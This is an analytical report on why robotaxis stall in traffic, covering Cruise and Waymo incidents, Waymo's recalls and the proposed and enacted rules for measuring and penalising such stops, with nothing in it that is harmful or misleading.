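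Researchers have studied city driving less. TRL, a British transport research organisation, put 60 people in an urban simulator to see whether they would behave differently around cars they knew to be risk-averse. The participants crossed junctions and overtook a slow vehicle, but no automated car stopped in front of them in either task. Hardly any studies with human drivers have examined long stops in junctions, which were San Francisco's main complaint.

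Stopping behind an obstacle can be safer than driving round it, even if an empty robotaxi that waits may look foolish to the people queuing behind. In another simulator experiment, 56 people sat at the wheel of an automated car that was about to stop because of an obstacle ahead. Nearly two-thirds intervened at least once, usually to overtake, which led to four accidents because they missed traffic coming up behind.

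### In the lane or at the kerb

Pulling over is better for the traffic behind, if the car can find somewhere to go. Field trials in *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-Assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) tested this with automated cars approaching a zone where automated driving was not allowed. If the driver did not take over, the car had to stop somewhere safe.

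Under one system of roadside messages, cars that could not find a safe spot stopped in the driving lane. Letting the cars drive further while searching made them more likely to find a spot, but those that still failed stopped closer to the restricted zone, where they were more likely to block all the traffic behind them. Under a second system, every car reached a safe spot.

These trials suggest that self-driving cars could avoid many in-lane stops if something outside the car helped them find another place to stop. But that help requires a working data link, and in the June 2022 outage Cruise's cars needed a place to stop because they had lost that link.

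*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compares a faulty car that brakes while still in its lane with one that moves out of the lane first. Braking in the lane opened a larger gap in the traffic, and the vehicle behind took longer to close it. The difference is seconds, far less than the minutes of delay that a car left standing in the lane can cause.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the decision to move a stopped car, advises remote staff to check whether a car standing in a lane can reach the shoulder, even slowly if a part has failed. It also notes that moving a car which other drivers expect to stay put can create new risk. In October 2023, a Cruise car caused serious harm when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Remote staff therefore need to know why the car stopped and what is around it before approving even a short move to the kerb.

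There are no street data to check how often Cruise's cars managed to pull over. San Francisco's log of stops left out cars at the kerb, and Cruise did not say where its 177 retrieved cars had stopped.

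## Whether other robotaxi fleets stop in the same way

Waymo's growth since Cruise lost its permit in October 2023 is a good test of whether the stops came only from Cruise's engineering and management. If they had, San Francisco's trouble with stalled robotaxis should have ended then. Waymo's fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026, nearly four times as many as Cruise had at its last recall.

Waymo's cars have stalled at dark traffic signals, in holiday crowds and in the way of fire engines. They have also driven into closed lanes and past school buses when they should have stopped.

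### Waiting for an answer at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and human drivers had to swerve round the cars.

A Cruise car had waited about 30 minutes at a dark signal in August 2023, and Cruise never published the cause. Waymo published an explanation within three days, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes, and it stays stopped until they answer.

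Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars sat at intersections while they waited.

A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 a minute arrive, hardly any car has to wait. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. These figures are invented because Waymo published neither rate. It also didn't say why the requests rose when they did. Unlit junctions may have become harder to read after the sun set, a few minutes before 5 p.m., or more signals may have failed by then.

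Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. and instructed its cars to park or return to their depots. Koopman told Fortune that operational management had failed, not the cars' software. That is a fair account of the delay, because a car that requests help and gets it within ten seconds doesn't block traffic.

But the cars also requested confirmation more often than necessary. Waymo admitted that it had set up the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was much smaller and had not yet adapted them. Staff now get an alert when requests jump, and they can mark a region as blacked out so the software can treat a dark signal there as probably out of power. If that reduces the number of requests, as Waymo says it does, then some of the trouble started with the software's uncertainty about dark signals, and a shortage of remote staff turned the resulting caution into a traffic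 jam.

The filing also gives a count of long stops, whether or not anyone had to fetch the car, which Cruise never provided. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo warned that this total includes stops for congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that nobody had reviewed each stop to check that the help was necessary.

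In more than 96 per cent of that evening's 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. So staff or emergency crews retrieved a car at most 63 times, and some of those cars had already parked out of the way. Both companies counted only retrievals in 2023, a method that would have missed all the other stops that evening.

At first Waymo treated the figures as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo representative Jack Stoddard told a state hearing on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Three weeks later the company released the count and said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. Both statements can be true, because a car can hold up a fire engine and then drive off before anyone gets in to move it.

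The pictures from that night looked much like those from June 2022, when Cruise's cars lost contact with a server. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks, but Waymo doesn't attribute the stops to lost connections, and a car with no connection could not have sent a request. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote staff.

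Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may have to free particular cars before the others can move. That is difficult if the company's software and staff deal with each car separately. An adviser could correctly tell a Waymo that its junction is clear, but the car would still be stuck if another Waymo in front of it was waiting for an answer.

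Elon Musk said the power cut had not affected Tesla's robotaxis (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). This is little evidence of how Tesla's software handles a power cut. In its questions about the power cut, the state commission used Tesla as its example of a company offering a driverless feature in a car that has a driver, who can cross a dark junction without asking anyone.

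### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

Mayor Daniel Lurie said in a statement quoted by Gazetteer SF that more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. Afterwards, Waymo cars stood still in nearby streets. NBC News counted at least a dozen in videos, according to iHeart's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). TNW's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) puts the number in the dozens, and KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) says more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show.

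The recorded cause is heavy traffic and unplanned road closures, which kept some cars out so long that their batteries ran down and tow trucks had to remove them. A flat battery is neither a perception error nor a broken part, and the company could have prevented it by calling cars back earlier or keeping them out of the area.

The batteries were probably not the only reason the cars stopped that evening. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie wrote that the cars were already struggling with the growing traffic and crowds before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, he wrote, they were stuck in travel lanes and had helped bring traffic to a standstill, with Muni shuttles trapped among them. If he is right about the order of events, some cars got stuck before they lost power.

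Without the cars' logs, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a car stopped because its software found no safe path or because traffic blocked it. A cautious planner would be expected to freeze in a dense crowd, but human drivers were stuck in the same jam. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company had successfully supported other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches.

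Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had described a related problem at a city hearing in March. He said that several cars sometimes drive one behind another, and that when the leader gets confused, "the rest turn into paperweights". Cruise cars had queued in much the same way in the Tenderloin in 2022. The two companies wrote their software separately, so the queues probably form because their cars often use the same routes and have no driver who can walk forward to find out what is wrong.

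Smaller blockages happened without any crisis. In a video posted on 20 May 2026, a woman sat behind two Waymo cars through ten green lights before she called 911, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. The cause is not on record, but the headline puts the stop at 50 minutes. Ten cycles of an ordinary signal take perhaps 10 to 20 minutes, so the rest of that time presumably passed after her call.

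### The regulator's letter about emergency scenes

When NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation in 2024, its summary did not mention emergency vehicles. In a letter to every developer of driverless cars dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) said it had found a "clear pattern" of these cars interfering with police and other emergency crews.

The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that some cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Cars had also failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, which Morrison called a functional insufficiency. He said emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Cruise's chief executive had reportedly used the term "edge case" to play down the dragging of a pedestrian in 2023.

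The letter names no company and no incident, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The cases that reporters connected with it all involve Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet:

- A TechCrunch investigation found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which emergency crews had to take control of a Waymo car. One of the officers was responding to a mass shooting.
- In late May a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route that fire engines were taking to a burning apartment building.
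- In June an officer moved a Waymo car to clear the road for crews on their way to a gas explosion at another apartment building.

Shepardson describes the Dallas case, and TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes the others. The six that TechCrunch reports may include the two cars that crews moved during the power cut.

None of these accounts explains why the car had stopped. Morrison's diagnosis is about the overall pattern and shouldn't be applied to the Dallas car, which could have been waiting for a remote adviser. His phrase "detect and appropriately respond" also covers two different failures: failing to detect a flare, which requires better perception to fix, and detecting it but stopping in front of the fire engine, which requires better planning.

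Still, the letter is stronger evidence than a collection of videos. NHTSA receives the companies' crash reports and can demand their logs. It also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because it was promoting driverless cars at the time. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that came with the letter, lists vehicle rules that the agency was loosening for the industry. But the letter doesn't include numbers, so a reader can't work out how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble.

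Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. He threatened no specific penalty, though TNW presented the letter as an order to fix the problem by then. Waymo did not immediately reply to Reuters. It had usually responded to such complaints by training emergency workers to deal with its cars, and had trained more than 25,000 by December 2025. Morrison instead held the developers responsible for solving the problem, much as San Francisco's fire chief had in 2023.

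### Cars that should have stopped

During the same twelve months, Waymo repeatedly had to correct the opposite mistake. The table lists four of its recalls. The first two rows come from reports Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The others come from Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), and Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

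| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Cause on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | The software decided that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into work zones at speed, at least 13 times in April and May | The software put other hazards first, failed to recognise the work zone, or both |
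| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November | The software did not properly recognise and avoid closed lanes |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Had a collision after following an officer's directions | Something temporarily hid the officer from the car |

The freeway trouble began in Phoenix in April 2026, when six cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. Waymo paused its freeway driving, changed the software and resumed on 25 June.

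On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day Waymo released an update meant to keep its cars out of closed lanes. Three days after that, three more cars drove into lanes that cones had marked as closed.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic while workers clear something from the road. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car eventually returned to the queue. The patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

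The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement to KQED, reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the traffic break had contributed to its decision. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, including in the other states where it operated. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was its second such halt in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes. At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix.

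These cases resemble those in which Cruise cars drove through caution tape in the March 2023 storm and into coned-off roadworks that spring. San Francisco could only guess from the outcome why the Cruise cars did this. Waymo, however, told the regulator that its cars may have failed to recognise the work zones, so a perceptual cause is at least partly on record for its cases.

### Why one fleet makes both mistakes

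A robotaxi can wait for permission to cross a dark junction and then drive past a row of cones at speed, because the two behaviours depend on different parts of the software, not on a single setting for caution. Several things can make a car cautious in one situation but not the other.

A car requests help only when its software flags uncertainty. At the dark signals, the software detected something unusual, so the car stopped and sent a request. In a work zone that the software failed to recognise, the car carried on as if the lane were open. Making the cars more cautious would have produced more requests at junctions but done little to keep them out of closed lanes. The software would need to recognise work zones better to avoid those lanes.

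Recognising a hazard does not always make a robotaxi stop, either. The recall report *26E035* says that some cars may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the work zone. A human driver squeezed by a lorry might also move across a line of cones, though rarely at full speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, which covers a recall over flooded roads, says that the car might detect water it could not cross and slow down without stopping.

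Priorities of this kind explain the school bus recall, the clearest case of a measure against blocking traffic causing cars to move when they should have stayed stopped. Waymo had built in features to keep its cars out of the way of buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software would sometimes determine that the car was in the bus's way and move it on, while children might still be crossing.

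The same feature would have been useful at Carl and Cole Streets in 2022, where a Cruise car blocked a tram. In both cases the car is stopped close to a large vehicle, but it should move out of the tram's way and must stay where it is for the school bus. A Cruise car made a comparable error in October 2023, when it pulled over to get out of traffic while a woman was underneath it.

Waymo's first fix for the school bus problem, in November 2025, was to stop the software from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. By then police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions. The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

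The traffic break on Interstate 280 may have a similar explanation, although the cause is not on record. Cities want robotaxis to go around stopped vehicles, because one that never does will wait behind every delivery van. Patrol cars stopped across a freeway with a gap beside them could look like the same problem. The difference is that the officers mean drivers to stay behind them, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that much of driving is social in this way. Hogan had not heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but worked out on first seeing one that a police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on should not be overtaken.

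When software loses track of a person, it can also lose the instruction that person gave. In the collision behind the fourth recall, the car followed the officer's directions until something came between them. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Uber's test car in 2018 and Cruise's car in 2023 also lost track of a person at a critical moment, with far worse results.

Finally, the harm done by stopping depends on the road. With the invented figures used earlier, a car on a city street should stop whenever the chance of a real hazard is above 0.1 per cent. On a freeway, someone could hit the stopped car from behind at 65 mph, so a needless stop might do 200 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for a missed hazard. The threshold is then 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. Under the same rule, a car that estimates a 5 per cent chance that the lane is closed would stop on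 the city street but keep driving on the freeway.

That reasoning favours driving on only if the only alternative is to stop dead. A car can also slow down, and Waymo's June update made its cars do so when they detect that they may be in a work zone. The update also let remote staff do more for cars that had already entered one. It is unknown whether Waymo's planner uses that reasoning to compare options.

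### How much the comparison proves

Waymo's record makes it unlikely that Cruise's pattern of stops was one company's fault. Both companies' cars had trouble with dark traffic lights, hand signals and cones, and both fleets had queues of stalled cars, even though the incidents were years apart and the software was different. Some problems do seem specific to Cruise, since Waymo's published accounts include nothing like Cruise's server failure of June 2022 or the retrievals that Cruise blamed on over-careful remote staff.

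It is much harder to say which fleet stopped more often. Waymo had 829 cars in the blacked-out part of San Francisco alone, while Cruise ran about 300 in the city at night in 2023. At the same rate of stops per mile, the larger fleet would block more streets and appear in more videos. A count of incidents therefore can't show whether Waymo in 2026 was better or worse than Cruise in 2023.

The counts aren't directly comparable either, because California's current definition of a stoppage, the two-minute one that Waymo used for the power cut, did not exist when Cruise was operating. Waymo submits such figures every quarter but claims confidentiality for them, and it stressed that releasing one day's total did not waive that claim. The public can therefore see how the fleet did on one of its worst evenings but has no figures for an ordinary Saturday to compare.

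Public attention also distorts the evidence. The video of the traffic break drew more than 3.3 million views, and the video of the two cars at the green light drew 4.3 million. A human driver who hesitates at a junction doesn't get that kind of audience. Recall reports are less affected, because companies have to file them whether or not anybody filmed the car, but they cover safety defects, so a car that harmlessly blocks a street for half an hour may never appear in one.

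It is hard to see a trend even in the freeway incidents, which Waymo counted itself. There were at least 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These similar counts don't necessarily mean little progress, because Waymo's freeway mileage could have been very different in the two periods. About 18 of the 24 entries also happened on four days. Cars with the same software presumably met the same roadworks and made the same mistake one after another, so the 24 entries may represent only about ten separate failures.

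There is little evidence from smaller fleets so far. NHTSA's inquiry into Zoox suggests that Cruise's robotaxis were not the only ones that braked too hard, but the inquiry is based on two crashes, which are too few to compare the fleets.

Waymo's cars have stopped to wait for remote confirmation at junctions where the traffic lights were out. By the company's own analysis, they still have a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, so a car that stops in bad places isn't necessarily bad at driving.

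## How to measure stopping when judging a deployed system

Regulators can't learn about blocked streets from crash data alone. Counting vehicle retrievals as well isn't enough, because that count would have missed nearly all of Waymo's long stops during the December 2025 power cut.

To judge how a fleet stops, an evaluator needs to know how often its cars stop in bad places, where they stop, for how long and why, and whom they hold up. The evaluator also needs the miles driven and a count of the times the cars kept going when they should have stopped. Without that count, a company could improve its stopping record by making its cars less cautious.

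### San Francisco's proposal

In January 2023, SFMTA asked the state to collect two rates per driverless mile from every driverless operator: unplanned stops in travel lanes, and lane-minutes of obstruction. Lane-minutes are the number of lanes blocked multiplied by the minutes they stay blocked. Each month, companies would report the location and duration of every stop, the car and permit involved, and the mileage under each permit. They would also report how far from the kerb their cars stopped for passengers and how long they stayed there, because a planned stop can block a lane too.

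A count of stops per mile gives a one-minute wait the same weight as a two-hour blockage. Lane-minutes account for duration but not location, so blocking a tram track counts the same as blocking a quiet lane. The three stops from September 2022 that SFMTA reconstructed show how much location matters. Rider-minutes here are the number of riders on the delayed bus or tram multiplied by the length of the stop in minutes.

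| Stop | Lanes or tracks blocked | Minutes | Lane-minutes | Riders | Rider-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Street | 3 | At least 13 | 39 | 45 | 585 |
| O'Farrell Street | 1 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 399 |
| Carl and Cole Streets | 2 | 7 | 14 | 140 | 980 |

Of the three stops, the one at Carl and Cole ranked lowest in lane-minutes but highest in rider-minutes. Rider-minutes still leave out the people waiting further along the route. SFMTA estimated that at peak hours the Mission Street stop could have affected roughly 6,000 riders, and the other two about 3,000 and 2,700. An analyst can work out such effects from the time and place of each stop and the transport agency's passenger data, but not from a citywide total.

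Counting stops requires a definition of a stop. In June 2023, SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority proposed in their *Joint Post Workshop Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* to count any unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that the car could not end without remote or on-site help. Each car would have its own record, so five cars stuck together would appear as five stops in one place. California's current definition sets the minimum at two minutes.

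Steven Shladover, one of the Berkeley researchers who compared robotaxi and human crash rates, wanted the state to go further and record every time a car requests human help. That would measure how often the software has low confidence in what to do, regardless of how fast staff respond. But a car that enters a closed lane without detecting a problem doesn't request help, so a low rate of requests doesn't prove that the software is good. The agencies therefore also wanted reports of erratic and unlawful driving, such as ignoring signs that reserve a lane for buses.

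### A rate and a total from Cruise's figures

Cruise's 177 retrievals in about 2.1 million miles took about 14 minutes each. That adds up to about 41 hours, or roughly 1.2 blocked minutes per 1,000 miles.

The result is rough because Cruise didn't say where the cars were. A car at the kerb blocks nothing, while one across two lanes should count double. San Francisco (2023), in a request for the state to reconsider its vote, also questioned the 14-minute figure because Cruise hadn't explained whether it measured the time from when the car stopped or from when staff decided that it needed a crew. If the cars had stood for an average of six minutes before that decision, the rate would be 1.7 minutes per 1,000 miles.

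The calculation also leaves out every stop that remote staff cleared, which could matter much more. At Cruise's rate of one remote assistance session every four to five miles, its cars would have had 420,000 to 525,000 sessions over the same distance. Most of them probably didn't block anyone, but Cruise never published the share that did. If one in a hundred left a car standing in a lane for 30 seconds, those stops would add 2,100 to 2,600 minutes and roughly double the total.

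Total blocking can also grow while the rate per mile falls. In June 2023, Cruise had one retrieval every 30,000 miles. At 14 minutes each, that comes to about 0.5 blocked minutes per 1,000 miles, 60 per cent less than its average for the year so far. But a fleet that drove 10 million miles a month at that rate would need about 330 retrievals and cause 78 hours of blocking a month. Cruise had averaged 27 retrievals and about 6 hours of blocking a month.

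Ten million miles a month is a realistic figure, because Waymo's 4,488 cars would reach it by driving about 75 miles a day each. If the retrievals were spread evenly across the 13 areas where Waymo operates, each area would have about 25 a month.

The rate of stops is the right measure for judging the cars, while the total number of stops in a city matters more for deciding how many cars its streets can take. SFMTA's proposal used both. Fleets would grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars. A company could carry paying passengers downtown at peak hours only after running a comparable service for several months without significantly disrupting traffic or public transport. The agency didn't say what rate would be low enough, and the state commission approved Cruise's expansion with no limit on fleet size.

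### The companies' objections

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected to the state's plans for new reporting. According to the SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Cruise considered the existing reports sufficient. All three argued that the timetable was too short to develop sound measures and that collecting the data would be difficult and expensive.

They were right that the terms needed clearer definitions, as the mismatched counts at the August hearing later showed. The agencies agreed that the definitions needed detailed discussion and that more workshops might help. But the lack of a definition is a reason to write one, and an advantage of the 30-second rule is that it doesn't depend on what a company chooses to call a minimal risk condition.

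The objection about feasibility was weaker. SFMTA had used a commercial system called Drivecam since 2009 and by then had it on 920 of its vehicles. Drivecam saves video when a bus brakes or turns too sharply, and a robotaxi already collects far more data than a bus. Cruise also produced its count of 177 at short notice, so it evidently had the records.

Confidentiality was harder to settle. Cruise had blacked out its mileage and even broad locations, such as postcodes, in its public reports. Without the mileage, only Cruise and the regulator could calculate a rate per mile. SFMTA replied that none of the data it wanted was private or a legitimate trade secret. That seems too broad a claim for mileage by district, which could show a rival where demand is strongest, but it is more convincing for stops, which anyone on the street can see.

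The agencies suggested that the commission decide in advance which items would be public, so that companies couldn't dispute disclosure each time they filed a report. The commission had presumed since 2020 that data from ride-hail companies was public. The dispute over robotaxi data has continued.

The companies also defended the stops themselves. In September 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told the Washington Post, "We're talking about a 15-minute traffic delay", and weighed this against a large public benefit. San Francisco replied that such a delay might only frustrate someone driving home but could be devastating for a fire crew.

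Vogt may have been right about most streets, though the city was surely right about some. Recording where each stop happened would show how many stops were on each kind of street. If the record also includes what the car was reacting to, counting a cautious stop doesn't imply that it was a mistake.

### A log that separates caution from faults

California's rules now provide a starting point for a better list of causes than the four Cruise used for its retrievals. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to explain how it will handle a car that reaches a minimal risk condition because its software fell back automatically, remote staff ordered the stop, the network failed, or hardware or software broke. A company that reports system failures in a permit application must describe all the factors that contributed to each failure.

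That list still doesn't clearly cover a car that waits in front of traffic cones because it can't determine how to proceed, even though every part works. The rule defines a system failure as a malfunction, including cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company could reasonably argue that such a stop isn't a system failure.

A more useful log would record separate facts about each stop instead of asking the company to pick one cause.

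| What the log records | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Network and server status before and during the stop | Outages |
| Fault codes, open doors, damage and physical contact | Breakdowns and interference |
| Every request to remote staff, their reply and its timing | Staff errors and slow answers |
| Objects detected, their forecast paths and the software's confidence | Errors in perception and prediction |
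| Whether the planner had a path, and which rule excluded the others | Over-cautious planning |
| What changed just before the car moved | Why it stayed so long |
| A reviewer's later judgement of whether the hazard was real | False positives |

A stop would count as perception-driven caution if the car's connection was working, no part had failed, nobody had touched the car or ordered it to stop, and the software was reacting to something it had detected or could not make sense of. The log should also record why the car stopped separately from why it stayed stopped. For Waymo's cars in the 2025 power cut, it would record that they stopped because they were uncertain about a dark traffic signal and stayed stopped because staff were slow to answer.

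Such a log would probably have settled the argument over the North Beach jam by showing whether each of the ten cars lost its connection before or after it stopped. Companies can supply most of these details, and NHTSA requested some of them from Cruise for its braking inquiry. A California bill from the 2023–24 session proposed a record for each stop, which in the version on LegiScan would also include the number of passengers and the road and weather conditions.

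Measuring stops would require the cars to save data about them. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision. A car that blocks a junction without hitting anything wouldn't trigger this recorder. Regulators could add a second trigger, such as 30 seconds of unplanned standstill, much as sharp braking triggers Drivecam.

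Someone also has to check the companies' reports. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported no pick-ups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb, although city staff believed its cars usually stopped in the travel lane. Each quarter, a regulator could compare the company's entries for a random sample of stops with video from the cars, 911 calls and footage from bus cameras.

### How often the cars ask for help

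Companies are most secretive about how often remote staff intervene to help their cars, which might be the best measure of the software's uncertainty. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about these staff. All seven refused to disclose this figure, according to the letter Markey (2026) sent to NHTSA the following month. The companies also differed in where their staff worked, what qualifications they needed and how much delay the connection could have. The inquiry was Markey's own, not the Senate's. He asked NHTSA to open a formal investigation, but acknowledged that remote help may be an important safeguard.

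The companies have some reason to worry that people would misread the number. It would combine routine confirmations with rescues, and a company that programs its cars to request help early would look worse than one whose cars proceed when the software is uncertain. But Cruise disclosed a figure in 2023, so disclosure is possible. Companies could make the figure more informative by also reporting how many requests came from cars stopped in a traffic lane and how long each car waited for an answer.

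### What regulators now require

California used to judge test cars largely by "disengagements". Justia's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* gives the old definition, which covered the self-driving mode switching off because of a failure or because safety required it. A driverless car that stopped in a junction with its system still on might never have counted as a disengagement.

The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilisations and hard braking among the events that companies must report, along with mileage and more of their collisions. A company that applies to run a commercial driverless service must report its test mileage and its immobilisations from the previous 12 months. The DMV can therefore calculate something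 close to the first rate that San Francisco asked for in 2023.

The rules also require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech reports that the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without suspending its whole permit.

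Penalties for blocking emergency crews will come later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, but it takes effect only on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) allows a city or county to sue for two kinds of civil penalty:

- Up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician immediately when it should, or fails to warn the local authorities at once about a fleetwide failure.
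- Up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs or interferes with emergency operations for more than 30 minutes, counted from the moment an official requests a technician.

The 30-minute clock starts only when officials request a technician, which makes the larger penalty hard to trigger. If they first spend 20 minutes talking to remote staff, those minutes don't count. In July 2023, fire crews took 30 minutes to clear one Cruise car and 17 minutes to clear another. Neither case would have qualified, even if the crews had requested a technician at the start.

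The smaller penalty could apply far more widely. A company must send a technician as soon as it learns of an incident that leaves its car obstructing traffic, however brief the obstruction. Read literally, the rule covers even a car that remote staff could free in a minute. Courts will have to decide how strictly to apply it, and they must consider how severe the obstruction was, how long it lasted and whether it was a repeat.

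Earlier drafts of the bill set firmer deadlines than the final law, which tells the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable response times. One California Legislature analysis describes a requirement for technicians to arrive within 20 minutes in at least 90 per cent of cases. Another describes limits of 5 minutes for moving an obstructing car that could still drive and 30 minutes for one that needed a crew or a tow truck. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected in April that the bill was too rigid and prescriptive. The 5-minute limit, at least, was risky because it could have encouraged companies to move a car before checking that nobody was underneath it.

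The law has a separate category for fleetwide failures, which covers faults in shared software, communications, navigation or operations that immobilise a substantial number of cars in one area. Cruise's server outage of June 2022 would qualify. Companies must also have enough capacity for the most remote sessions they expect at once, although the duty to respond immediately doesn't apply when an outside phone network fails.

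The statistics may be the most useful part of the law for measuring stops. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of immobilisations, obstructions and response times, and the DMV must publish a summary for each manufacturer. The law doesn't require the records to include causes or mileage. The public could therefore learn how often each fleet blocked the road, but not how often perception was the cause.

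San Francisco may act before 2028. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a city supervisor wanted local fines. Texas now requires state authorisation for driverless fleets. Operators there will also need emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

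Federal regulators have mostly relied on pressure, including NHTSA's July 2026 letter about emergency scenes. After the letter, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), NHTSA began work on a national performance standard, with a three-year, $5 million partnership, and invited comments on remote assistance and emergency crews. Representative Kevin Mullin also introduced a bill that would create a 30-second emergency hotline, let officials keep self-driving cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and require minimum performance standards within two years.

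As Fischer describes them, none of these steps would make companies report ordinary blockages. Federal action could even weaken state reporting, because Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary national programme that could override state laws.

Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closer to requiring a log of causes. Since 2021 it has required owners of driverless cars to store data when a remote supervisor intervenes or something disrupts the car's operation. The data include the software's status, the weather, the delay and bandwidth of the connection, and any commands sent to the car from outside.

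### Two ways to define safety

Regulators also have to decide what standard to judge this data by. According to Koopman and Widen, Waymo and Cruise have mainly promoted a test called positive risk balance. In its usual form, a fleet passes if it causes less harm than human drivers would over the same distance. The test's great strength is that it measures deaths and injuries, and anyone with good data can check the result. If the comparison with human drivers holds, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is a large benefit that no number of blocked lanes outweighs.

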